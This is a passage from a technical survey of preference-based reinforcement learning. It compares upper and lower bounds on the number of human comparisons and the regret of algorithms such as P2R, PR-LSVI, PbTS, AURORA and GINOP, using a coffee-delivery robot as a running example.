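Suppose the robot's reference trip ended at the stuck door, and the person values an arrival at between 0 and 1 and a step in the lounge at between −1 and 0. P2R asks about the first successful corridor trip because plausible rewards for it range from 0 to 1. It also asks about the first lounge trip because the lounge penalty is still unknown. Every later trip has the same features as one of these three, so P2R can label it without help, even if the robot needs a million more episodes to learn about a thousand doors. REGIME, by contrast, would submit a second trip that ends at a stuck door for labelling, even though it ties with the reference trip.

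### Few trajectories, many repetitions

The number of comparisons depends on how accurate the labels must be. Let g(ε) be the reward error that the learner tolerates: if every label is within g(ε) of the true value, the learner still finds an ε-optimal policy in its usual number of episodes. P2R sets ε₀ = g(ε)/2. Let dim be the eluder dimension, at scale ε₀, of the reward class enlarged by constants. Wang and colleagues prove that the learner then needs no extra episodes and

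dim²/(α²·g(ε)²) = κ²·dim²/g(ε)²

comparisons, up to logarithms. The proof multiplies the number of trajectories that lead to questions by the number of repetitions.

1. After m comparisons, the observed share of wins is off by about 1/√m. The link function has a slope of at least 1/κ, so the label is off by at most about κ/√m. With m of order κ²·dim/g(ε)², this error is at most ε₀/(4√dim).
2. The squared errors of dim such labels add up to at most ε₀²/16, so the true reward stays in the confidence set.
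3. Every function in the set is within ε₀/2 of the labels, measured by the root of the sum of squares, so any two functions are within ε₀ of each other. If they still differ by 2ε₀ on a new trajectory, that trajectory is ε₀-independent of the labelled ones.
4. The trajectories that lead to questions therefore form a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension measures, and there are at most dim of them.

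In terms of the counting lemma, the repetitions make the labels so accurate that one bin is enough.

With dim = 20, κ = 5.1 and g(ε) = 0.02, at most 20 trajectories lead to questions, but people must compare each of them with τ₀ about 1.3 million times. The practical advantage is that training pauses at most 20 times and any number of annotators can work during each pause. But as with Kong and Yang's labels, the guarantee doesn't cover a person who repeats her errors. Wang and colleagues' extension, where people rank K trajectories at once, has a similar difficulty. It saves a factor of up to K by putting many copies of the same two trajectories into one ranking, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person probably wouldn't rank the copies independently. Different annotators could answer once each, provided they share one reward and differ only in their random errors.

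### Whether comparisons grow with episodes

Wang and colleagues state that the number of queries does not scale with the number of episodes the learner needs. This is true if dim and g(ε) are fixed, but g(ε) depends on the learner, and dim can depend on the size of the environment. The paper combines P2R with three existing algorithms. UCBVI-BF handles tables of states and actions. GOLF searches a class F of value functions, and its episode count depends on the Bellman-eluder dimension d_BE, which measures how hard those functions are to learn. OMLE searches a class P of transition models, and d_P measures the difficulty of that class. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its OMLE entries are for one exploration policy per round.

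| Learner | Tolerated error g(ε) | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | ε/H | H³SA/ε² | κ²H²S²A²/ε² |
| GOLF | ε/(H√d_BE) | d_BE·H⁴·ln\|F\|/ε² | κ²H²·d_BE·dim²/ε² |
| OMLE | ε/√dim | H²d_P·ln\|P\|/ε² + H·dim/ε | κ²·dim³/ε² |

UCBVI-BF and GOLF require a reward at every step, so when these learners are used, people compare the immediate rewards of single state-action pairs. Only OMLE uses comparisons of whole trajectories.

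In the tabular case, the tolerance is an error of ε/(4H) per step, which changes the value of any policy by at most ε/4. A policy within ε/2 of the best for the labels is therefore within ε of the best for the true reward. The tolerance does not depend on the number of states, but dim, which equals SA, does. With H = 10, 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 10⁹ episodes and 2.6 × 10¹³ comparisons, or 26,000 comparisons per ten-step episode. In general, the ratio of comparisons to episodes is κ²SA/H, so the query bound exceeds the episode bound in all but the smallest environments.

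Most of these comparisons are avoidable. P2R makes its labels about √dim times more accurate than the learner requires, so that they can be used to infer the rewards of other inputs. In a table, the reward of one state-action pair gives no information about any other, so this extra accuracy is useless. Labelling each of the SA pairs to within order ε/H takes only κ²H²SA/ε² comparisons, or 2.6 × 10⁹ in the example, which is still more than the number of episodes.

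With GOLF, the difficulty of the environment affects the number of comparisons through g(ε). If d_BE is four times as large, the learner tolerates only half the error and people must make four times as many comparisons. A tabular learner can represent any reward, so inaccurate labels give it a slightly different problem. GOLF is more sensitive to these inaccuracies because its class of value functions may not contain a good solution to the altered problem.

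For any learner without a known tolerance, Wang and colleagues replace each reward with a random reward of 2H or −2H that has the same mean. If the learner needs C episodes, an error of 1/C in the original rewards changes the probability of any whole sequence of random rewards by at most a factor of e, so the learner's chance of failure at most triples. Every algorithm therefore tolerates an error of 1/C. But with g(ε) = 1/C, the query bound becomes κ²·dim²·C², which grows with the square of the number of episodes and is worse than asking about every episode once.

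### One comparison in every iteration

OMLE's query bound contains nothing about the transitions, but it grows with the cube of dim. Wang and colleagues attribute this to P2R's treatment of the learner as a black box, and they modify OMLE to use the answers directly. The modified algorithm, P-OMLE, keeps all reward functions and transition models that explain the data nearly as well as the best ones. In each iteration it finds the policy that could have the largest advantage over τ₀ under any plausible combination, runs it, and requests one comparison with τ₀. Both the number of episodes and the number of comparisons are at most of order

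H²d_P·ln|P|/ε² + κ²H²·dim·ln|R|/ε²,

again with one exploration policy per round. Here R is the class of reward functions.

P-OMLE's bound is linear in dim, while P2R's is cubic, but the new factors H² and ln|R| offset part of the gain. For a linear reward with d weights, both dim and the logarithm of the covering number are of order d, so P2R's bound scales as κ²d³/ε² and P-OMLE's as κ²H²d²/ε² plus a term for the transitions. With d = 20 and H = 10, P-OMLE's reward term alone is five times P2R's bound. P-OMLE has the smaller bound only if d exceeds H² and the transitions are easy to learn.

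The transition term is in the query bound because P-OMLE asks a question in every iteration. If it asked only when plausible rewards differed by more than about ε on a trajectory, then by the counting lemma people would answer at most about κ²·dim·ln|R|/ε² questions, however hard the transitions were to learn. This rule would not need P2R's repetitions.

### Noise in place of a search

Wu and Sun combine a skip rule with an exploration method that ordinary planning software can run. Their algorithm for linear Markov decision processes, PR-LSVI, explores using random noise. Each round proceeds as follows.

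1. From the answers so far, the algorithm computes the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward weights.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the estimate, with more noise in directions that earlier comparisons have tested less.
3. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates future rewards by least squares and adds more noise where it has little data about the transitions. Where the data are too sparse for any useful estimate, it assumes the highest possible future reward.
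4. It runs the best policy for these noisy estimates, and also runs the policy it computed in the previous round.
5. It draws pairs of reward weights at random from the distribution in step 2 and computes how much they disagree, on average, about the reward difference between the two trajectories. If the average exceeds a threshold w, a person compares the trajectories.
6. It updates the transition data in every round, but updates the reward's design matrix only after a comparison.

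Suppose the robot already knows that an arrival is worth 1, and it estimates the lounge penalty at 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.3. The lounge is better than the corridor only if the penalty is below 0.1. The noise produces such a penalty in about 16 percent of rounds, so the robot occasionally tries the lounge. Suppose it does so after taking the corridor successfully in the previous round. Two random draws of the penalty differ by 0.34 on average, which exceeds w = 0.1, so the robot asks the person about this pair. Further answers reduce the noise, and the questions about the pair stop when the standard deviation falls below 0.089. The robot then chooses the lounge in fewer than one round in a thousand.

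After the questions stop, the noise in the reward weights no longer shrinks. The robot keeps making occasional mistakes, so with a fixed threshold, regret grows in proportion to T.

In step 4, the algorithm can use ordinary dynamic programming because a noisy reward is still a sum over steps. The noise must also make the new policy look good often enough. Wu and Sun prove that in each round, with probability at least 2.5 percent, the new policy's estimated lead over the previous policy is at least as large as the best policy's true lead. This small probability is enough, but it multiplies the regret bound by about 40. The proof requires the comparison policy to be independent of the current noise, as the previous round's policy is. Using the previous policy also keeps regret low, since each policy runs as the new one in one round and as the old one in the next. Running a fixed poor policy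 for comparison would add regret in every round. P2R avoids this repeated regret because it records τ₀ only once.

### The bounds for PR-LSVI

Let B be a bound on the length of the weight vector, and let γ = √(κ + B²). For a threshold w, Wu and Sun bound the regret over T rounds by order

wT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

and the number of comparisons by order d⁴γ⁴/w², up to logarithms.

The elliptical potential argument gives a smaller count. For Gaussian noise of scale σ, the average disagreement in step 5 equals

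(2σ/√π)·√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x),

where x is the feature difference of the two trajectories and Σ is the design matrix. PR-LSVI therefore measures the same uncertainty as REGIME, and for linear rewards it need not draw any samples to compute it. Every question has a squared uncertainty of at least πw²/(4σ²). These squared uncertainties add up to at most order d, and σ² is of order γ²d, so the number of questions is at most of order d²γ²/w².

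The dependence on κ needs a correction in the other direction. If the link function's slope is at least 1/κ, the squared difference between two preference probabilities is at least 1/κ² times the squared difference in reward. The printed proof uses a factor of 1/κ, but that bound is false even for the linear link function (x + 1)/2, one of the paper's own examples. Replacing κ with κ² in the definition of γ repairs this step. The count is then of order (κ² + B²)d²/w², with the same factor κ²d² as for REGIME.

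The table shows T^(2β) for comparisons and T^(1−β) for regret at T = 10⁶, using the thresholds w = T^(−β) described earlier and leaving out all other factors.

| Threshold | Comparisons | Regret | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁶ | 1 |
| T^(−1/4) ≈ 0.03 | 10³ | 3 × 10⁴ | 0.03 |
| T^(−1/3) = 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 0.01 |
| T^(−1/2) = 0.001 | 10⁶ | 10³ | 0.001 |

Reducing regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The best threshold depends on how comparisons are weighed against lost reward. If one comparison counts as much as one point of lost reward, the sum of regret and comparisons is smallest at a threshold near T^(−1/3), where it is about 20,000, compared with about 33,000 at T^(−1/4) and a million at T^(−1/2). Wu and Sun cite a lower bound under which no algorithm can improve the powers of T in this tradeoff.

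The omitted factors are so large that the theorem gives no useful guarantee at T = 10⁶. With d = 20, H = 10, κ = 5.1 and B = 1, the last term of the regret bound is about 5 × 10¹⁷, far more than the total reward available in a million rounds. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) misquotes the bound by multiplying √T by high powers of d and H. Those powers belong to a term that does not grow with T, so the guarantee eventually becomes useful, but only after an enormous number of rounds. Even the smaller query count from the elliptical potential argument is about 2.4 million at the threshold of 0.03, which is more than one query per round. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

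### Searching plausible rewards or drawing them at random

For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun propose PbTS, which starts from a prior distribution over reward functions and transition models. After each round, it updates the distribution to take account of the new data. It then draws one reward and one transition model, runs the best policy for them, and compares the result with a trajectory from the previous round's policy. The rule for asking is the same as in PR-LSVI. PbTS requests a comparison if two rewards r and r′, drawn independently from the updated distribution, satisfy

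average of |(r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)) − (r′(τ₀) − r′(τ₁))| > w,

where τ₀ and τ₁ are now the two trajectories of the current round.

The expected number of comparisons is at most of the order of the smaller of two quantities,

κ√(T·ι)·dim₁/w and κ²·ι·dim₂/w²,

up to logarithms. Here dim₁ and dim₂ are the ℓ1 and ℓ2 eluder dimensions of the reward-difference class at scale w/2, and ι is the logarithm of a covering number for that class. The ℓ2 bound has the same form as the count for P-OMLE with a skip rule, and apart from logarithms it does not depend on T or the transitions.

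The ℓ1 bound has the smaller dimension but grows faster with T. For w = T^(−β), it grows like T^(β+1/2), while the ℓ2 bound grows like T^(2β). At T = 10⁶ and β = 1/4, ignoring κ and ι, the ℓ1 bound is smaller only if dim₂ is more than 32 times dim₁. In the coffee example with ε = 0.1, dim₂ was 8 and dim₁ was 5, so the ℓ2 bound would be far smaller. Wu and Sun leave open whether a bound of order T^(2β)·dim₁, which would combine the smaller dimension with the slower growth, is possible.

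Estimating disagreement from random draws of the reward is much easier than searching a confidence set. P2R must find the two plausible functions that disagree most about each new trajectory, which is as difficult for neural networks as the search in Kong and Yang's method. PbTS only has to evaluate random draws on two trajectories. If the disagreement is roughly Gaussian, 400 pairs of draws estimate its average to within about 4 percent, and the same draws can be reused for every trajectory until the next answer arrives. Obtaining the draws is the hard part, and Wu and Sun suggest approximating them by bootstrapping, which trains several models on random resamples of the data.

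However, an average can miss a disagreement that a search would find. Suppose only one of 1,000 rooms is worth visiting, all rooms are equally likely to be that room, and the robot can visit one room per episode. Some plausible rewards assign 1 to the room it has just visited and others assign 0, so a rule that searches for the largest disagreement requests a comparison. But two rewards drawn at random almost always assign 0 to the rooms in both trajectories, so their average disagreement is only about 0.004. With w = 0.01, PbTS never requests a comparison and keeps picking rooms at random.

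This conflicts with the stated regret bound for PbTS, which implies that the average loss eventually falls to about w, up to logarithms. PbTS chooses its policy to suit the reward it has drawn, so that reward always assigns 1 to the room the robot visits, while independent draws almost never do. The regret bound for PR-LSVI has a factor of √d next to wT because its analysis allows for this dependence. A rule for PbTS that searches all plausible rewards would avoid the problem, and the counting lemma would still give the ℓ2 bound on comparisons. The rule that uses independent draws takes less computation, but it is safe only if the threshold is low enough to detect rewards that are individually unlikely.

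Exploration by random noise can be worthwhile even if the skip rule uses a search. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) credits Wu and Sun with the first computationally efficient algorithm for preference-based learning in linear Markov decision processes, but describes the linear assumption as restrictive. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomized exploration in general decision processes, provided a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm is available for planning. P2R can also run efficiently if its learner does, as with UCBVI-BF in small environments.

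### Questions with predictable answers

All these rules measure disagreement about rewards, not uncertainty about the person's answer. If the gap between two trajectories is 9 under half the plausible rewards and 10 under the other half, the average disagreement is 0.5, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm asks a question. But as in the earlier example with these gaps, one answer gives the algorithm almost no information.

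P2R is especially prone to this problem because its reference trajectory, τ₀, comes from a random policy and never changes. As the learner improves, its trajectories outperform τ₀ by more and the comparisons become more lopsided. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst-case slope 1/κ. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a result of this kind for bandits, where each episode is a single choice. The leading term of its regret bound depends on the slope when two optimal choices are compared, which for the logistic link function is 1/4, its largest value. The result concerns regret rather than the number of comparisons, and it would not help P2R with a poor reference, because the link function is flat at the gap between a good trajectory and τ₀. To benefit, P2R would have to replace the reference as the learner improves.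 PR-LSVI and PbTS already compare recent policies with each other, although their query bounds still contain the global κ.

Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about the answer itself. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) approximates the distribution over reward models with a Gaussian around the fitted one. In one of its two modes, the algorithm pairs the current best candidate with the rival whose predicted probability of winning is most uncertain. That probability is almost the same for gaps of 9 and 10, so the algorithm would prefer a closer rival. A skip rule based on this measure would avoid the uninformative question but leave the size of the gap unknown. The size can matter when transitions are random, because the choice between a risky policy and a safe one can depend on how much a success is worth.

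## How many comparisons are unavoidable

The query counts so far are upper bounds, meaning that a particular algorithm can succeed with that many comparisons. A lower bound is a number of comparisons below which every algorithm fails on some problem, however it explores and whichever pairs it submits. Most lower bounds for comparisons follow from the limited information in a single answer.

### The information in one answer

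Suppose the robot with the cup already knows its building perfectly, except that the lounge penalty could be either 0.05 or 0.15. The corridor policy is worth 0.9, and the lounge policy is worth 0.95 with the smaller penalty or 0.85 with the larger one. Taking the wrong route loses 0.05, and choosing the route by coin toss loses 0.025 on average, whichever penalty is correct. With a target of ε = 0.02, the robot has to find out which penalty is correct.

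The most informative question compares a successful corridor trip with a lounge trip. The person prefers the corridor trip with probability σ(0.05), about 51.2 percent, if the penalty is small, and σ(0.15), about 53.7 percent, if it is large.

Statisticians measure how well an answer separates two hypotheses by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the hypotheses assign to the answer. The divergences of successive answers add up. If the reward difference of a pair is x under one hypothesis and x + g under the other, the divergence for the logistic link function is about

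σ′(x)·g²/2,

and never more than g²/8, because the slope is at most 1/4. Here g is 0.1, so one answer contributes at most 0.00125.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality turns this into a minimum number of answers. If D is the total divergence, the probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at least e^(−D)/2, whatever rule the robot uses to decide. To be wrong at most 5 percent of the time in either case, the robot needs D to be at least ln 5, or about 1.6, which takes about 1,290 answers. Counting how often the corridor trip wins and picking the closer of the two percentages takes about 4,300, so the bound is within a factor of four of what this rule needs.

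If the two candidate penalties were 0.075 and 0.125, g would be half as large and the bound would be four times as high, about 5,150 answers. In general, two rewards can differ by only about ε and still require different policies, so the number of comparisons must grow like 1/ε². More episodes cannot replace the answers, because the recorded trips contain no information about the penalty. Choosing each pair in response to earlier answers does not lower the bound either, since no pair contributes more than g²/8.

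### Many unknowns at once

For small state spaces, Xu and colleagues state that every method needs on the order of SA/ε² comparisons. They carry this bound over from learning with observed rewards, call the step straightforward, and give no proof. The step takes some care, because in hard environments for ordinary reinforcement learning, finding the good action often depends on learning the transition probabilities, which a robot could do without human comparisons.

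The difficulty has to come from the reward instead. Suppose a random first step takes the robot to one of S rooms, each with A buttons, and one button in each room is worth more than the others by a small amount of order ε. The robot must find the best button in each room separately, which takes about A/ε² comparisons per room.

In the earlier example with H = 5, S = 20, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 4,000 comparisons, and the 100,000 for PPS is H² = 25 times as large.

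Spreading the rewards over the whole episode closes part of this gap. Suppose the robot enters a random room at every step, and the good button in each room is worth 4ε/H more than the others. Missing it at a quarter of the steps loses ε. Because the buttons differ by only order ε/H, finding the good one in a room takes about AH²/ε² answers that involve that room. A comparison of two trajectories involves up to 2H rooms, so one answer can provide information about many rooms. The total is still at least of order HSA/ε², or 20,000 in the example. This differs from the bound for PPS by a factor of H.

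The same reasoning gives a lower bound in terms of the number of reward weights. Suppose the reward is linear in the positions of d switches, and each switch adds 4ε/d more in its right position than in its wrong one. A policy with a quarter of the switches wrong then loses ε. Changing which position is right for one switch changes the reward difference between any two trajectories by at most 8ε/d. Each answer therefore contributes at most 8ε²/d² toward determining that switch's right position, so the robot needs on the order of d²/ε² answers. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* cites a related regret bound of order d√T for linear rewards.

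REGIME uses Hd features, so its lower bound is of order H²d²/ε². With H = 10, d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 million comparisons. The smaller of its two upper bounds was about 500 million.

A lower bound proportional to the eluder dimension holds for some reward classes but not for all. If one of n rooms is better than the rest by an amount of order ε, the eluder dimension is n, and finding the room takes about n/ε² comparisons. But in the earlier example of the unknown spill limit, the dimension is 1,000 and ten well-chosen labels are enough.

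### Low regret forces questions

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, prove a lower bound on the comparisons that a low-regret algorithm needs in contextual bandits. In every round, the learner sees a context, such as a user's request, plays two actions, and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. If an algorithm's expected regret over T rounds with A actions is at most of order √A·T^(1−β) on every problem, then on some problem it must ask for at least order T^(2β) comparisons.

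The proof starts with a bandit without contexts. Each action gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability near one half and 0 otherwise, and the learner decides in each round whether to observe the reward.

1. Let every inferior action be worse than the best one by Δ. Choose one inferior action and build a second version of the problem, in which it pays 2Δ more and is therefore the best by Δ.
2. A learner that plays this action in more than half of the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the original problem. If it plays the action in at most half of the rounds, it loses at least TΔ/2 in the second version.
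3. Suppose regret is at most C·T^(1−β) in both versions, and set Δ = 40C·T^(−β). By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the total divergence between the versions must then be at least ln 5.
4. Only rounds in which the learner plays this action and looks at the payment add to the divergence, by about 8Δ² each. The learner must therefore look about 0.2/Δ² times.
5. This holds for each of the A − 1 inferior actions. With C = √A, the total is of order A/Δ², or T^(2β).

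(The printed proof uses too strong an inequality in the third step, but this affects only the constants.)

An algorithm that learns from comparisons can also be used to solve an ordinary bandit problem. Whenever the algorithm asks for a comparison, the learner plays both actions, observes their rewards and reports the action with the higher reward as the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. As in the earlier conversion of labels into comparisons, this gives a linear link function. Each comparison uses two reward observations, so an algorithm that made too few comparisons would solve the bandit problem with fewer observations than it requires.

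A bandit is a decision process with a single step, so an algorithm that works for all decision processes must also work for bandits. Lower bounds on comparisons for bandits therefore also hold for decision processes. They apply in full even to designs that separate exploration from comparisons, because a bandit has no transitions to learn and the separation does not reduce the number of comparisons needed. Upper bounds for bandits do not necessarily hold for decision processes, since a bandit algorithm may fail when its actions determine which states it sees next.

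With β = 1/2, regret is of the optimal order √T and the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to T. The constant is tiny, however: for ten actions and a million rounds, the proof shows only that about 110 comparisons are needed. The theorem is more useful for the powers of T. Wu and Sun's algorithm, PR-LSVI, matches these powers, as does the earlier design that explores for T^(2/3) rounds before committing to a policy (β = 1/3).

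### Two ways around 1/ε²

The hard problems in this proof have a gap Δ that shrinks as T grows. If the gap has a fixed lower bound, the competing hypotheses cannot come arbitrarily close, and Δ replaces ε in the count. Kong and Yang's margin has this effect on the number of labels.

Sekhari and colleagues need a weaker condition for comparisons, namely that the best action in each context beats every other action by at least Δ. Inferior actions may tie with one another. Their algorithm, AURORA, keeps every preference function that fits the past answers and asks for a comparison only when these functions disagree about the best action. Under the gap condition, such a disagreement means that two functions differ by at least Δ on some pair of actions. The counting lemma limits how often this can happen, so the number of questions is at most of order dim²/Δ², omitting the number of actions, the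 confidence radius and logarithmic factors.

If the gap is small in some contexts, the bound gains a term that grows with the square of the number of rounds in which those contexts appear. With ten actions, a thousand such rounds add 100,000 to the bound. This is probably a weakness of the analysis, since those rounds themselves can cause at most a thousand questions.

A margin reduces the dependence on T but does not remove it. If an algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, it must request at least order (A/Δ²)·log T comparisons once T is large. The logarithm arises because a learner that stops asking keeps some fixed chance of having chosen the wrong action, and that mistake adds Δ to its regret in every later round. A learner that accepts a fixed risk of failure, such as 5 percent, can stop asking permanently.

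AURORAE extends AURORA to full decision processes by running one copy of it for each of the H steps. The expert compares two actions by the reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards, and AURORAE asks at most H times as many questions as AURORA. This is imitation learning, which aims to do at least as well as the expert, so the learned policy is not guaranteed to be optimal. The learner can still outperform an expert who judges single actions well but does not always take the best one.

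Changing the goal is another way to avoid the 1/ε² dependence. Engineers who train language models often subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves away from a reference policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies such penalties in contextual bandits where preferences may be circular. One action beats another with probability σ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are the features of the two actions and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The penalty can be any strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some parabola.

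With such a penalty, a small error in the estimated preferences shifts the best policy only slightly, and a slight shift near the optimum reduces performance very little. Lee and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. Keeping the loss to order ε therefore requires an estimation error of only order √ε, which takes about 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². One of their algorithms explores for about √T rounds, fits the matrix to the answers and commits to one policy, with a total regret of order √T. Over a million rounds, it uses about 1,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. Without a penalty, the theorem of Sekhari and colleagues implies that achieving the same regret takes on the order of a million comparisons.

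The result assumes an exploration policy that covers every direction of the feature space. The saving disappears as the penalty weakens, and the algorithm then has to explore for about T^(2/3) rounds.

### Whether κ is necessary

The table compares lower and upper bounds without constants and logarithms. B and L again limit the lengths of the weight and feature vectors.

| Problem | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
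|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, small state space | HSA/ε² | H²SA/ε² (PPS) | H |
| Comparisons, linear reward with Hd features | H²d²/ε² | (κ²H²d² + H⁴d²B²L²)/ε² (REGIME) | κ² and H² |
| Comparisons, regret of order T^(1−β) | T^(2β) | T^(2β) times powers of d and κ (PR-LSVI) | powers of d and κ |
| Regret, linear bandit with comparisons | d√T | d√T + κd³ | none for large T |

κ appears only in the upper bounds. If every informative pair had a reward difference near the maximum R, an answer would contribute only about g²/(2κ) to the divergence, and separating two hypotheses would take on the order of κ/g² answers. This is κ times as many as for direct reports of the reward, whereas REGIME's bound contains κ². The extra factor comes from an analysis that combines the flattest slope of the link function with the largest noise. For the logistic link, these never occur together, because the answers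 to a lopsided comparison are nearly always the same and therefore contain little noise. The bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, with √κ in the regret, already has the smaller dependence.

Even a single factor of κ is avoidable if the learner can find pairs that are more evenly matched. The algorithm in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, called GINOP, does this for bandits. In each round it plays the two actions x and x′ that maximize the sum of their estimated rewards plus the remaining uncertainty about their difference. A lopsided pair must contain a poor action, so such pairs become rare as the regret per round falls. The proof expresses this as an inequality of the form

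regret ≤ a + b·√regret,

where a contains only the slope for evenly matched pairs and b contains κ. Solving it gives a regret of at most a + b², up to a constant factor, and only b² depends on κ.

The analysis required a new version of the eluder dimension because the usual one can grow with κ. According to the paper, Bakhtiari and colleagues proposed measuring the dimension only among functions close to the true one, but the regret the learner accumulates before getting that close can grow in proportion to T.

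The locally sensitive eluder dimension avoids this preliminary stage. It asks whether a function q that predicts the earlier answers almost as well as the true function q* can still be wrong about a new pair z. The pair counts as a surprise if

σ′(q*(z))·(q*(z) − q(z))² > ε².

An error about a lopsided pair has little weight because the slope σ′ is small there. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d up to logarithmic factors, regardless of κ.

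For linear rewards, GINOP's regret is of order d√T + κd³. The second term does not grow with T, but it can dominate for a long time. With d = 20 and κ = 22,000, it is about 1.8 × 10⁸, and d√T exceeds it only after about 8 × 10¹³ rounds. In simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP's regret was much lower than this, and lower than that of three existing algorithms for linear rewards.

The paper concludes that learning from preferences can be as efficient as learning from observed rewards. This result does not extend to all decision processes, because a person compares trajectories, and two equally good policies can produce trajectories of very different quality.

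Suppose a robot can make a safe delivery worth 2 points or attempt a risky one, which succeeds one time in five and otherwise earns nothing. A success is worth either 9.5 or 10.5 points, and the robot must learn which by asking a person to compare outcomes. The risky policy is worth 1.9 or 2.1 points on average, so the wrong choice loses 0.1. Only comparisons between a success and one of the other two outcomes provide any information, and their reward difference is at least 7.5, so the person almost always prefers the success whichever value is correct. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the robot needs at least 11,000 answers to be right 95 percent of the time. If it could compare a success with a known outcome worth 10 points, the same inequality would give a minimum of only 13.

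The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the size of the reward. If a success happens one time in ten and is worth 19 or 21 points, the wrong choice still loses 0.1 points, but the robot needs at least 65 million comparisons. For successes worth about R points, the lower bound is of order κ/(R²ε²), so a factor close to κ is unavoidable when transitions are random, even if the algorithm chooses its pairs perfectly.

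This also limits what the local measure of the slope suggested by Wang and colleagues could achieve, since the slope is tiny for every informative pair in the example. Their model allows comparisons only between trajectories that the algorithm has produced, so the robot cannot invent a better reference. An environment with outcomes worth 4, 6 and 8 points would solve the problem, because the robot could then compare neighbouring outcomes and add up the differences. The example is also consistent with the polynomial bound that Chen, Chen and colleagues obtained for language models, because a language model chooses its response directly, so good responses can be compared with each other.

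### When no number of comparisons is enough

The two kinds of delivery become harder to tell apart as the judge becomes more decisive, and impossible to tell apart if the judge never errs. The robot with the cup faces the same problem. A successful corridor trip is worth 1, a trip that ends at the stuck door is worth 0, and the lounge trip is worth something in between. An error-free judge always prefers the successful corridor trip to the lounge trip, and the lounge trip to the failed one. The corridor policy has a value of 0.9, so it is better than the lounge policy if the lounge trip is worth 0.6, but worse if the lounge trip is worth 0.95. The judge gives the same answers in both cases, so a million comparisons give the robot no more information than three. Wang and colleagues use a gamble of this kind to prove their impossibility result for error-free answers.

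Noise alone does not solve the problem if the link function is unknown. In another example by Wang and colleagues, people prefer outcome s₁ to s₂ 70 percent of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80 percent of the time, and s₁ to s₃ 90.3 percent of the time. A logistic link function fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link function with slope 1 for reward differences up to 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond that fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

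Suppose action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ otherwise, while action b always leads to s₂ and is worth 0. Action a is worth −0.024 under the first explanation, so b is better, but 0.005 under the second, so a is better. (The paper prints the two probabilities in reverse, which would make b better under both explanations.) More comparisons would only confirm the same three percentages, which fit both explanations. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model resolves the ambiguity by assuming the logistic function, so if that assumption is wrong, an algorithm can choose the wrong action with high confidence.

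Preferences between policies can also be circular even when every trajectory has a definite reward. Xu and colleagues prove that this can happen with an error-free judge. Suppose each of three policies produces one of three rewards with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.5 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of nine equally likely pairings. Raising A's best reward from 0.9 to 1 makes A the best policy, and raising C's from 0.7 to 0.75 instead makes C the best, but neither change alters the outcome of any comparison.

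A learner could adopt PbOP's goal of winning at least half of the comparisons against every other policy. Picking one of the three at random achieves this, but it ignores how large the rewards are. According to Wang and colleagues, a policy that meets this goal also maximizes the reward if a reward model describes the preferences and the transitions are deterministic.

If the judge's answers are noisy and the link function is known, an algorithm can estimate the rewards of individual trajectories and average them for each policy, as REGIME does with its features. Circular preferences between policies then do no harm, but they can still harm PEPS because it chooses actions by which policy wins more often.

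## Choosing comparisons in batches from collected trajectories

REGIME chooses all its comparisons before receiving any answers, while the coupled loop chooses each one after the previous answer. An algorithm can also collect trajectories for a while, send people a selected batch, and use their answers to decide where to explore next. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues developed such a method for linear rewards by first removing the search over pairs of policies and then adding the batches.

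### Drawing a reward at random

Their first algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for planning, which must find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Each round goes as follows.

1. RPO fits the reward weights to all answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws a random list of weights from a normal distribution around this estimate, with more spread in directions that earlier comparisons have tested less.
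3. The ordinary algorithm finds a good policy for the drawn reward.
4. RPO runs this policy and the one from the previous round, one episode each.
5. A person compares the two trajectories, and RPO updates its design matrix Σ.

PR-LSVI explores with similar noise but works only for linear transitions. RPO works in any environment where step 3 is possible.

The random draw replaces REGIME's search for the pair of policies with the largest uncertainty √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the difference between their average features. Up to a constant, this uncertainty is the largest lead that one policy could have over the other because of an error in the estimated weights. The plausible errors form an ellipsoid, and it is hard to search over both policies and errors. But once the weights are fixed, finding the policy with the largest lead over the previous one is an ordinary planning problem.

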